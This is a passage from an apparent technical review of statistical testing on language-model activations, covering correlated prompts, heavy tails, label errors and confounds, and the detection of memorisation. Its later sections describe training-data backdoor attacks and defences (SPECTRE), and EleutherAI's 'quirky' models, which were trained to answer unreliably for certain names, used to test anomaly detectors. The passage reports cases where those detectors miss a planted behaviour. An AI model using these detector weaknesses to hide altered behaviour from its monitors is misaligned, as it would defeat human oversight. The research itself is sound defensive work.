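With 8 subjects, 100 questions in each and a within-subject correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1+99\times0.3=30.7$, so the 800 questions provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. If every subject belongs entirely to one set, a test that treats all 800 as independent uses a standard error 5.5 times too small and rejects a true null hypothesis about 72% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the false positive rate to about 16%.

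Adding more questions per subject barely helps. Ten per subject are already equivalent to about 22 independent questions, and no number can give more than $G/\rho\approx27$. Doubling the number of subjects doubles the effective sample size. Helm and Priebe found a similar pattern in their simulated surveys. For a fixed number of queries, adding paraphrases almost always gave more power than adding shoppers or repeated answers. They estimated that a paraphrase's effects on different shoppers had a correlation of 0.09 to 0.48, depending on the model. Ignoring this correlation caused larger errors as the sample grew. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the sign test's false positive rate rose from 27% with 10 shoppers to 65% with 50.

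The same problem undermines the bias corrections in high-dimensional tests. Chen and Qin's correction removes all the bias only if the prompts are independent. When prompts share a template, the dot products between different prompts are biased too. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, suppose the 100 prompts in each set come from five templates, with a correlation of 0.3 within each template. The statistic then averages about 472 when there is no true shift, although the standard formula gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.8. Leaving out every pair from the same template removes the bias, but the standard deviation still has to account for having only ten templates across the two sets.

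Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad show that a probe can score well on a meaningless division when questions are split at random. They sorted their 16 exam subjects alphabetically and put the first eight in one set and the last eight in the other, a division the model should not represent. They scored probes by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the result over the two classes. Guessing gives about 0.5. When they split the questions at random, so that every subject appeared in both the training and the test data, a probe on OLMo 3 7B scored 0.802, with $p=0.0001$. When they held out whole subjects and shuffled the labels by subject, the score fell to 0.574, with $p=0.228$. The first probe could succeed by identifying a question's subject and learning which set that subject was in. It scored higher on this meaningless division than a probe tested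 on held-out subjects scored on the real division into knowledge and reasoning, which was 0.781.

A correlation $\rho$ between the activations of prompts from the same template increases the variance of the difference between the two sets' averages when all of a template's prompts have the same label. If each template instead supplies equal numbers of prompts to both sets, its contribution to the activations cancels in the difference. The variance is then $1-\rho$ times what it would be with independent prompts, so a correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of prompts needed by 30%.

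### Heavy tails and dominant dimensions

Language model activations are often far from normally distributed. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations in the intermediate layers of Llama and Qwen models, where a few coordinates become large together, often several orders of magnitude larger than typical values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no higher than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance there, while in models without them it took hundreds. Researchers therefore can't assume that a test that works on one model will work on another.

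The outliers are hard to remove by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested small models with a separate, protected channel for the information they use to predict the next token. The outlier still formed inside that channel, again in a fixed coordinate at the start token.

An outlier at the start token makes mean-pooled activations depend on prompt length. If that token has a value of 8,000 in one coordinate and the other tokens are near zero, the average is about 400 for a 20-token prompt and 200 for a 40-token prompt. Two sets of prompts that differ only in length would then show a large mean shift. Leaving the start token out of the average avoids this.

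When one direction holds nearly all the variance, Chen and Qin's statistic follows a shifted chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom under the null hypothesis, instead of a normal distribution. The chi-squared distribution has a longer upper tail, so the test produces too many false positives. The false positive rate is 6.8% at the 5% level. At the 0.1% level, which a researcher might use after correcting for many tests, it is about 2%, or twenty times the intended rate. Shuffling the labels gives the right false positive rate, but it can't restore the power lost to a dominant direction. MMD with a Gaussian kernel loses power too, because the distance between two vectors depends almost entirely on the coordinate with the most variance.

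Heavy tails mean that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, even within a single coordinate. The usual measure is kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. The sampling variance of an estimated variance is approximately $(\kappa-1)\sigma^4/n$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, so heavy tails make variances harder to estimate. Braun built a simulator to imitate a transformer's residual stream, and its activations have a kurtosis of 9.3. At that kurtosis, a test that assumes normality, such as Box's M, would reject equal variances in a single coordinate about a third of the time even when the true variances are equal. Tests on means are less affected, because the average of 100 moderately heavy-tailed values is close to normal. Extreme prompts mainly reduce the power of those tests.

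Covariances can also differ between the sets. In a supplementary comparison of two groups of benchmarks, most of them with images, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad measured the similarity of the covariance matrices on a scale where 1 means the matrices have the same shape. The similarity was 0.42 in Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.08 in Gemma 4 31B. These values are probably lower than most comparisons would give, because the groups differed in format and in how many tasks used images. Hotelling's test assumes equal covariances. When the covariances differ and the sets are unequal in size, it fails in the same way as the permutation test. In the earlier example with 50 and 150 prompts, it also rejects about 15% of the time.

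### Wrong labels

Suppose a share $e$ of the prompts in each set belongs in the other one, and the errors are otherwise random. The first set is then a mixture of $(1-e)$ parts $P$ and $e$ parts $Q$, and the second is the reverse. Their means are

$$\tilde\mu_P=(1-e)\mu_P+e\mu_Q,\qquad \tilde\mu_Q=e\mu_P+(1-e)\mu_Q,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\tilde\mu_P-\tilde\mu_Q=(1-2e)\,\delta .$$

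With 20% of the labels wrong, 60% of the shift remains. The number of prompts needed for a given statistical power is inversely proportional to the squared shift, so the researcher needs $1/0.6^2\approx2.8$ times as many. With 10% of the labels wrong the factor is 1.6, and with 40% it is 25.

The flips also change the covariance within each set:

$$\tilde\Sigma_P=(1-e)\Sigma_P+e\Sigma_Q+e(1-e)\,\delta\delta^\top .$$

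The last term is extra variance along the line between the two means, because each set now contains some prompts from the other side. For a shift of one standard deviation and an error rate of 20%, it raises the variance in that direction by 16%, and the factor of 2.8 becomes 3.2. The second set gains the same term, so it cancels when one covariance is subtracted from the other. The covariance difference also shrinks, to $(1-2e)(\Sigma_P-\Sigma_Q)$.

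Label errors add a term to the covariance difference that does not cancel when the two sets have different error rates. If a share $a$ of the first set and a share $b$ of the second are mislabeled, the term is $[a(1-a)-b(1-b)]\,\delta\delta^\top$, where $\delta$ is the difference in means. With a shift of two standard deviations, 20% errors in the first set and none in the second, the first set has 64% more variance along the shift even if $\Sigma_P=\Sigma_Q$. A covariance test can detect this difference, although the true distributions differ only in their means. Unequal error rates are likely when one set is a curated list and the other is the unfiltered results of a keyword search.

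Random label errors do not produce false positives when $P=Q$, since mixing two identical distributions gives the same distribution. They lower the score of any probe tested against the faulty labels. If a fraction $e$ of the labels in each set is wrong and the probe's true AUROC is $A$, the measured value is $\tfrac12+(1-2e)(A-\tfrac12)$. A perfect probe therefore scores only 0.80 when 20% of the labels in each set are wrong.

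Some labels can't simply be corrected, because people disagree about whether a sentence is toxic, persuasive or hateful. This affects the hate-speech labels used by Ponde and colleagues. Asking more annotators helps to find careless mistakes, but on a contested prompt it only measures more precisely how divided people are. Keeping only the prompts on which all annotators agreed usually makes the difference between the sets larger, but the result may not hold for contested prompts.

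### Labels that stand for something else

Many labels are assigned to whole datasets rather than individual prompts. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad gave every question in a subject the same label, although clinical and physics questions can require both factual knowledge and reasoning. A wrong subject label affects every question in that subject. If one of the eight subjects in each set belongs in the other set, 12.5% of the labels are wrong and the mean shift shrinks by a quarter, however many questions each subject contributes.

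A dataset label also carries along everything else that distinguishes the datasets. Suppose that an activation vector depends on the property of interest, $y$ (1 for prompts in the first set and 0 in the second), and on prompt length, $\ell$:

$$h=\alpha+\beta y+\gamma\ell+\text{noise}.$$

The mean shift is then $\beta+\gamma(\bar\ell_P-\bar\ell_Q)$, where the bars denote average lengths. A larger sample estimates this sum more precisely but doesn't separate its two terms. Random label errors make a real difference harder to detect, but a confound can produce a highly significant result even when $\beta$ is zero.

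In the comparison of knowledge and reasoning, the knowledge questions averaged 179 tokens in OLMo's tokenizer and the reasoning questions 135. A classifier given only short character strings from the prompts reached a macro-F1 of 0.768 on held-out subjects, and one given only single words and word pairs reached 0.701. Regressing such features out of the activations is a partial remedy. When Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad removed the variance that character strings could predict linearly, the probes' scores fell by 11 to 19 points. This drop is not proof that wording explained the original scores, because the adjustment also removes any genuine signal correlated with wording. The adjustment also left some differences between subjects, since a question's subject could still be predicted well from the adjusted activations.

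The risk is clearer in studies of whether a model saw a text during training. Researchers often label texts from before the model's training cutoff as seen and later ones as unseen, so the two groups also differ in topic and vocabulary. Braun cites Das and colleagues, who found that on several such benchmarks a classifier could reach a high AUROC without access to the model. He also cites an activation probe by Liu and colleagues (not the group that worked on learned kernels). Its AUROC was 0.698 on a benchmark split by date, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on deliberately contaminated models, where the seen and unseen questions came from the same dataset. The comparison is imperfect because these models were different and had seen the questions only once or twice, but the results fit the view that the probe was partly detecting dates.

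Braun therefore requires that, if the model has not been trained on either set, someone who sees only the text should be unable to tell which set a prompt came from. Assigning prompts to the sets at random before training achieves this exactly, but only the model's developer can do it. An alternative is to commission new prompts that match the old ones. GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems, was written to match the older GSM8K on how many people could solve each problem, how many steps it took and how large the answer was. A simpler method is to match on length alone, by sorting the prompts into ten length bands and keeping equal numbers from each set in every band. Matching doesn't control for differences that the researcher didn't think of, and differences in format are a particular problem for prompts that resemble tests.

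### Checking the assumptions

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets ran under the same numerical settings | Rounding differences line up with the labels, and generated text diverges | Rerun some prompts with another batch size and at 32-bit precision |
| Observations are independent | Standard errors are too small and false positives multiply | Compare the variance between templates or subjects with the variance within them; hold out whole groups |
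| No direction dominates the variance | Normal approximations fail at strict thresholds, and shifts in other directions are hard to detect | Compute the share of variance in the largest components; repeat the test without the largest coordinates |
| Tails are close to normal | Box's M and similar tests reject equal covariances too often | Compute the kurtosis; compare the formula's p-value with one from shuffling the centred vectors |
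| Covariances are equal | Hotelling's test and permutation tests for a mean shift have the wrong false positive rate when set sizes differ | Compare the covariances; repeat the test with equal numbers of prompts |
| Labels are correct | The mean shift shrinks, and unequal error rates create a covariance difference | Relabel a random sample from each set without seeing the original labels |
| Annotators agree | The result depends on whose judgement defined the sets | Measure agreement; repeat the test with a stricter and a looser definition |
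| The label fits every prompt in a dataset | Errors come in blocks, and more prompts from the same datasets do not help | Label a sample of individual prompts |
| The sets differ only in the property of interest | The activations reflect length, topic, date or format | Predict the label from length alone and from the text alone, using held-out groups |

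## Evidence from simulated activations

When a test on activations from two real sets of prompts gives a significant result, researchers usually can't tell whether it is a false positive, because they don't know the true distributions. In a simulation, they generate many datasets of artificial activation vectors for which the null hypothesis is true and run the test on each. Every rejection is then a false positive, so the share of datasets with a rejection estimates the false positive rate.

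The precision of that estimate depends on the number of simulated datasets, $R$. If the true rate is 5%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/R}$, which is 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 datasets and 2.8 for 60. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026), a proposal for checking consciousness tests carried over from brains to language models, allows the measured rate to exceed 5% by at most two standard errors. This limit is 6.4% for the 1,000 datasets it uses per condition, and would be 10.6% for 60.

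### A test for memorised questions

Braun used simulation to design his test for memorised benchmark questions. The test compares a set of questions that may have been in the training data with a set of similar questions that were not. A linear probe should be able to separate the two sets if training left a trace in the activations, but it will also pick up any difference in wording.

The activations come from the question alone. A model that has memorised a question is more likely to answer it correctly, so activations that included the answer might only reflect the model's confidence in its answer. The probe would then detect the inflated benchmark score without helping to explain it.

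The probe is the ridge regression described earlier. Its predictions are a fixed matrix $\Pi$ multiplied by the labels. Row $i$ of $\Pi$ has zeros for every question in the same cross-validation fold as question $i$, so no label contributes to its own prediction. With 1,000 questions per set and 2,048 dimensions, building the matrix took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4 seconds. Refitting the probe for every shuffle would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours.

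### Two simulators

Braun wrote two simulators, each producing 12 layers of 96-dimensional activations for 200 suspect and 400 reference questions. One draws independent, normally distributed activations at each layer. The other imitates a residual stream, in which each layer adds to the previous layer's activations.

| Property | Simple simulator | Residual-stream simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in vector length across the layers | ×1.00 | ×1.75 |
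| Correlation between the first and last layers | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Kurtosis (3 for a normal distribution) | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| Share of variance in the largest direction | 2.5% | 18.8% |

In both simulators, the two sets differ in wording even when the model has memorised nothing. The hypothesis $P=Q$ is then false, so rejecting it in a permutation test is correct. Braun's narrower null hypothesis is that the model has not memorised the suspect questions, so a rejection caused by wording alone counts as a false positive.

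In the simulators, wording is a property that varies from question to question and is more common in one set. An earlier version tied wording to the set labels, so it did not vary within the reference set. A correction estimated from the reference questions could not work in that version, so the correction seemed useless until Braun found the mistake.

### Four errors and their corrections

Braun measured these false positive rates at a nominal 5%:

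| Choice | False positives | Correction | False positives after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the accuracy of a text-only probe | 3% to 99% | Compare layers with one another | At most 2.5% |
| Assume wording is equally detectable at every layer | Up to 72% | Subtract a measured baseline | 3% to 8% |
| Bootstrap the questions with the probe fixed | 3% to 9% | Shuffle the labels and refit the probe | 2% to 2.5% |
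| Estimate the baseline from half as many questions | 22% | Use equal numbers | 7% |

Subtracting a text-only probe's accuracy is meant to control for wording, so that the remaining accuracy comes from the model. How well this works depends on how many features the text-only probe uses. The false positive rate was 3% with 96 features (as many as the activations have dimensions), 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. A probe with more features has more weights to estimate from the same questions, so it estimates them less accurately. As features were added, the text-only probe's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, even though the sets differed in wording by the same amount, and the model's apparent advantage grew. A real text control can easily have thousands of features because it counts short character strings.

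The number of dimensions distorts other measures similarly. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) estimated the Mahalanobis distance between two identical distributions, where the true distance is zero, in simulations with 768 dimensions and 300 examples. The usual formula gave 3.24 standard deviations. Estimating the mean difference separately on two halves of the data, so that the errors were independent, and multiplying the two estimates reduced this to 0.50.

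*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes the same problem in comparisons of two models. If two unrelated models each had 1,024 independent coordinates, the standard form of linear centred kernel alignment would average about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs, where 1 means identical representations. Searching over pairs of layers for the best match raises the score further. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling how inputs are paired between the models and recomputing the reported score, including the search.

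Braun's solution is to compare layers with one another. Let $A_\ell$ be the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $A_{\text{text}}$ the accuracy of the text-only probe. If the weights $w_\ell$ add up to zero, then

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell-A_{\text{text}})=\sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell ,$$

so the text-only accuracy cancels, however many features it used. The weights rise with depth, so the test now asks whether the sets become easier to separate in later layers. It can't detect memorisation that adds the same accuracy at every layer.

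This contrast causes the second error if wording is easier to detect at some layers than at others. For example, suppose three layers have weights of −1, 0 and 1. If wording alone lets the probe reach 60%, 65% and 70% accuracy, the contrast is 10 percentage points without any memorisation. If the accuracies are reversed, the contrast is −10 points, and memorisation has to overcome that deficit before the test can detect it. In the simple simulator, making wording easier to detect with depth raised the false positive rate to 28% and then 72%. In the residual-stream simulator, accuracy fell from 75% at the embedding layer to 66% at the last layer, and the test lost all its power.

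The correction is to measure the effect of wording with a placebo comparison. The researcher splits the reference questions into two groups that differ in some surface property of the text, called the surface key, and trains the same probe to separate them. The model has seen neither group, so the accuracy $A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}$ reflects wording alone. The corrected statistic is

$$T=\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\big(A_\ell-A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\big).$$

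The placebo groups should differ in wording about as much as the real sets do. Braun therefore tries several splits and keeps the one whose accuracy at the embedding layer, before the model has done any processing, is closest to the real comparison's.

A bootstrap that keeps the probe fixed leaves out the variation from fitting it. Here the evidence from Braun's study is weak. He reports 40 to 60 simulated datasets per condition, and with 60 the bootstrap's highest rate, 8.7%, is only 1.3 standard errors above 5%. Hai and Li give stronger evidence for the same mechanism. They ran a complete probing procedure on noise with meaningless labels, with 1,000 datasets in most conditions. If a probe's scores are independent of the labels, the standard deviation of its AUROC is

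$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{12\,nm}},$$

or 0.033 for two sets of 150 prompts. In cross-validation, the scores depend on the labels of the other folds, and the actual standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times $\sigma_0$. A test that used $\sigma_0$ had a false positive rate of 7% to 11%.

They had also averaged the AUROC over five random divisions into folds. Treating these as five independent experiments raised the false positive rate to 22–32%, because all five used the same prompts. Using $1.4\,\sigma_0$ as the standard deviation lowered it to 2–4%. But they chose 1.4 to fit these simulations, and it was too small when data points were duplicated, giving a false positive rate of 12%.

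Researchers still make this mistake with real activations. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of whether a language model's activations reveal that its answer is correct, kept the probe's scores fixed while shuffling the labels. The paper acknowledges the problem and does not claim statistical significance.

The fourth error comes from a mismatch in sample size. Probe accuracy rises with the number of training questions, and can rise more at some layers than others. A placebo estimated from fewer questions can therefore have a different profile even if wording has the same effect. This is why Braun requires twice as many reference questions as suspect questions. The smaller placebo caused extra false positives in the simple simulator, but its size made no difference in the residual-stream simulator.

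After these corrections, the test detected memorisation about 80% of the time when memorisation raised probe accuracy by one to two percentage points between the embedding layer and the best layer. The false positive rate is less certain. The highest measured value was 8.3% (5 rejections in 60 datasets), which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 18%.

### The corrected test on real models

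Braun then applied the test to two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. These open models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. For each model, he compared 500 GitHub passages from the training data with 500 that the Pile's creators had held out, and did the same for Wikipedia. A text-only classifier could not tell the sets apart (49% to 52% accuracy). The test found no significant difference in any of the four comparisons (p = 0.94 to 1.00), which is plausible because the models were trained on each training passage only about once.

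Braun also ran a comparison for each model on WikiMIA, a dataset of Wikipedia text from before and after the training cutoff. The text-only classifier was right 86% of the time, and Braun gives no verdict. The WikiMIA baselines show that real models can depart far from the assumed flat profile. Placebo accuracy peaked in the middle layers and varied across layers by 12.6 percentage points in the larger model and 29.1 in the smaller, compared with only 3 to 4 points on the Pile. Braun reports a correlation of 0.87 between text-only accuracy and this variation, but the six comparisons form two clusters, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between WikiMIA and the Pile.

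The most informative comparisons used models that Oren and colleagues had contaminated on purpose. They had inserted randomly selected questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, either 7 or 50 times into the training data of models with 1.4 billion parameters. Because the selection was random, the seen and unseen questions did not differ systematically in wording. For each number of repetitions, Braun tested activations from the full text of each item and from the question only.

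One of the four comparisons, for full items repeated 7 times, was significant (p = 0.0075), although 50 repetitions should leave a stronger trace. With only the question, the same items gave a contrast in the opposite direction. The full-item result became significant only after the placebo correction, so Braun checked how much the correction varied.

The shuffles held the correction fixed, although its standard deviation over eight random splits of the reference questions was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled statistic. If the two sources of variation are independent and the ratio of their standard deviations is $r$, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ times the one the test assumed. For the significant result, $r=1.31$, so the factor is 1.65. Dividing by this factor reduces the z-score from 2.43, which corresponds to the reported p-value of 0.0075, to 1.47. Braun added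 random variation of the same size as the correction's to the shuffled values and got p = 0.0745.

By the same arithmetic, a test that ignored the variation would have a false positive rate of 16% to 19% at a nominal 5% level. The revised p-value is approximate, because a standard deviation estimated from eight splits is accurate only to within about 27%. That would put the p-value between roughly 0.04 and 0.10. The two sources of variation may also not be independent, because they share reference questions. Braun treats results this close to the threshold as unresolved.

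The simulators did not reveal the problem because their surface key was too accurate. It came directly from the property that made the simulated questions differ, so different splits gave similar baselines. On real text, a researcher doesn't know which property matters and has to use a rough substitute. The groups are then close to arbitrary, and the baseline changes from one split to the next. When Braun made the simulated key less accurate, the baseline's standard deviation rose about twentyfold.

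This is hard to reconcile with another of Braun's simulations, in which a less accurate key reduced power from 83% to 45% but kept the false positive rate at or below 5%. Braun concluded that a bad key makes the test more likely to miss real changes, but not more likely to report false ones. The real comparisons suggest that a bad key can also make p-values too small.

A simulation can prove that a procedure is broken. If a test rejects a true null hypothesis 72% of the time on simulated activations, researchers can't rely on it for other activations with the same property. A good result is harder to generalise because it covers only activations like the simulated ones. Mathematical proofs are similarly limited to cases where their assumptions hold. Hai and Li prove that if activations are equally noisy in every direction, the share of variance along the highest-variance direction indicates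 how far apart two groups are, even without labels. In real language models, the highest-variance directions often have nothing to do with the groups, and this share did not reliably predict how well probes performed.

### True null hypotheses in real networks

The split-half check described earlier uses real activations, and its null hypothesis is true. But the halves do not differ systematically in wording, so the check can't show whether a correction for wording works.

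Brain researchers tried to get real null data by analysing scans of people at rest as if they had been doing a task. *Cluster failure revisited* describes the dispute over whether such scans are fair null data. *Accurate autocorrelation modeling substantially improves fMRI reliability* notes that some brain regions are active at rest, so an apparent response there may be real activity. It also warns that results from simulated scans may depend heavily on how researchers model the noise.

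*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, for comparison with a trained model. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper compares sentiment probes trained on film reviews at every layer of BERT with probes trained on 100 randomly initialised copies. The probes on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than those on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better on the trained model's middle layers than on the random copies.

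Probes that succeed on random networks are detecting a real difference between $P$ and $Q$, because positive and negative reviews contain different words, and even a random network turns different words into different vectors. Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether training made sentiment easier to read from the activations. This comparison is therefore better than label shuffling for determining whether a probe's success reflects what the model has learned or only the wording of its prompts.

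A useful null for a test of memorisation would be two sets of prompts on different topics, both written after the model's training cutoff. The wording would differ and the activations would be real, but the model could not have memorised either set. Braun's placebo is such a comparison, but he uses it to calculate the correction, so checking the correction would require further sets of unseen prompts.

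## Experiments with a known difference

Simulated activations come with a known answer but may not resemble real ones. Researchers can get a known answer with real activations by altering some of the inputs, or by training a model to behave differently on them, and then checking which methods detect the change. This measures a method's sensitivity to the planted difference. It is a weaker guide to unplanned differences, which may be subtler, vary more from prompt to prompt, or lie along other directions.

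### Image classifiers

In 2017, Grosse and colleagues ran such an experiment with adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. They applied the MMD test to the images and could tell adversarial sets from ordinary ones with 10 to 100 images in each. Carlini and Wagner soon found attacks that this test missed. Gao and colleagues blamed the untuned Gaussian kernel, and detected the attacks with a tuned kernel on features from inside a trained network. They also replaced label shuffling with a bootstrap for dependent data, because adversarial images may not be independent.

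In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton used planted shifts, such as added noise and changed class frequencies, to compare many combinations of dimension reduction and statistical test. The best combination reduced each input to a trained classifier's output probabilities. It then used a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the whole distribution of each probability between the two samples, with a Bonferroni correction.

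*MAGDiff* (2023) improved on those output probabilities by using activations from inside the classifier. It weights each image's activations by the network's connections, then measures how far they lie from the average for each class. When the experimenters added Gaussian noise to 100 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, these distances revealed the shift in 81% of runs, compared with 30% for the output probabilities. The gap varies with the type of shift and the number of images.

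How well a detector works also depends on the network. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, scored individual images by the Mahalanobis distance of their activations from those of normal images. In a standard classifier, these scores distinguished adversarial images from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. In a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, they did no better than chance. That training is meant to stop small changes in an image from altering the output, so it probably makes the activations change less too.

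### The quantum entropy score

A harder problem is to find a few tampered inputs mixed in with ordinary ones. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks on a classifier's training data. For example, the attacker changes one pixel in some photographs of trucks, labels them as deer, and adds them to the training set. With 250 such images among 5,000 genuine ones, the trained classifier gave the attacker's label to 89% of test images with the altered pixel and classified 92% of ordinary images correctly.

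An earlier defence found the direction along which the activations of all the "deer" images varied most, and removed the images that lay furthest along it. This worked with 512 or more tampered images but failed with 64 to 256. Suppose that 125 tampered images lie five standard deviations from the 5,000 genuine ones along some direction. They make up a share $f=0.024$ of the total and add $f(1-f)\times5^2\approx0.6$ to the variance in that direction, which rises from 1 to 1.6. If the genuine images have a variance above 1.6 in any other direction, the defence uses that direction instead.

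Hayase and colleagues therefore whiten the activations first. They reduce the dimension, estimate the mean and covariance of the genuine images with a method that tolerates some contamination, and rescale so that genuine images have a variance of about 1 in every direction. A direction with a variance of 1.6 then stands out. Each image gets a quantum entropy score,

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right),\qquad \tilde\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde h_i\tilde h_i^\top,$$

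where $\tilde h_i$ is the whitened activation vector and $\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\tilde\Sigma$. The exponential is a matrix exponential, which keeps the principal directions of $\tilde\Sigma$ and changes only their weights. A direction with variance $\lambda$ gets the weight

$$\exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda_{\max}-1}\right).$$

Directions with no excess variance have a weight of 1, and the direction with the most has a weight of $e^\alpha$, or about 55 at the recommended $\alpha=4$. Setting $\alpha=0$ weights all directions equally, which gives the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared distance along only the direction with the most excess variance.

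An intermediate value of $\alpha$ helps when the tampering affects several directions. In one attack, the 250 tampered images came in two groups, each with its own altered pixel. After Hayase and colleagues removed the 375 highest-scoring images, 69 tampered images remained with $\alpha=0$, 97 with the top direction alone, and 30 with $\alpha=4$.

### Models that answer differently for different names

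EleutherAI used the same score to look for a change it had trained into language models. Its researchers made what they called "quirky" models by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on questions that mention a character, such as whether the character thinks a certain city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The training answer was correct when the character was Alice, and when the character was Bob it followed an unreliable rule that was sometimes right. The detector had to recognise Bob prompts after being given only Alice prompts. Paul Christiano called this kind of task mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs that a model processes in an unusual way without knowing beforehand what that way looks like.

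In the first version, published in 2023, detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could do well just by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing. EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detectors were fitted on trusted prompts, which used four of the Alice-like names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts used the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 of the Bob-like names, and came from the hardest quarter. Both kinds of test prompt now had unfamiliar names and hard questions, so a detector could no longer use these features to tell them apart.

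The simplest detector measured the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean, using the trusted covariance matrix. The quantum entropy detector whitened the test activations with the trusted covariance and looked for directions with excess variance in the test batch. It never saw which test prompts were Bob's, but it did need the whole batch, so it could not judge the first unusual prompt as it arrived. Combining scores across layers, EleutherAI reported a mean AUROC of 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.936 for quantum entropy. Few of the individual datasets were close to either average:

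| Dataset | Mahalanobis distance | Quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.595 | 0.637 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (NLI) | 0.568 | 0.814 |

Using the test batch helped most on sentiment and NLI. EleutherAI expected it to help in this experiment because Bob always follows a single rule, so the batch contains many examples of the same anomaly. If every anomaly were different, there might be no shared direction to find.

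In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for more than 95% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 95% of the hard ones. The trusted activations therefore came almost entirely from prompts where the model was about to answer "true". When the two characters disagree on a hard question, the correct answer is usually "false" and Bob's is usually "true", so Bob's prompts may resemble the trusted ones more than Alice's do. The scores fit this explanation. On questions where the characters disagreed, Mahalanobis distance along the top principal components had an AUROC of 0.195, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it usually ranked Alice's prompts as more unusual. On questions where they agreed, the AUROC was 0.496.

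Label imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, because the population questions had the same problem and both detectors still achieved perfect separation on them. In plots of Mistral's layer 16 activations on those questions, the first principal component separated Alice from Bob and the second separated easy from hard questions, so the planted difference and the shift in difficulty lay in different directions. On sentiment, the plots for the same layer separated true from false answers but not Alice from Bob.

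NLI was difficult for detectors based on activations but not for those based on attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if one of its attention heads produced its average output. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.908 when computed from these estimated effects and 0.568 when computed from activations. On sentiment, activations did better, with an AUROC of 0.687 compared with 0.404 for the estimated effects.

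### Names or behaviour?

A detector could succeed by responding to the faulty rule, or only to the kind of name in the prompt. Mahalanobis distance did about equally well on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer (0.866) and where their answers differed (0.856), so it was not specifically detecting wrong answers.

Modular addition provides a stronger test, because Mistral never properly learned to answer these questions differently for Bob. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that the quantum entropy score still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to represent the two groups of names differently without teaching it to answer them differently. A change in activations can therefore be easy to detect even when behaviour has hardly changed.

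EleutherAI repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which it had held back to check its methods. Detectors did about as well as before on arithmetic but poorly on everything else, and the mean AUROC for quantum entropy fell from 0.936 to 0.791. That mean covers ten datasets, including three (SciQ, NLI and hemispheres) where Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no anomalous behaviour to detect. Without those three, the mean is about 0.90. But Llama did learn the behaviour for population and sentiment, where the scores were only 0.538 and 0.789, compared with 1.000 and 0.975 for Mistral. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop an important new behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect.

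### Why a large shift can escape a detector

The distance between the average Alice and Bob activations explained most of the variation in detector performance. EleutherAI measured it with

$$S=\frac{\|\hat\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\hat\mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma_{\text{both}})},$$

where $\hat\Sigma_{\text{both}}$ is the covariance matrix of all the test prompts together. For sets of equal size, a small $S$ is about twice the mean-shift ratio $R$. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1, apart from those on SciQ.

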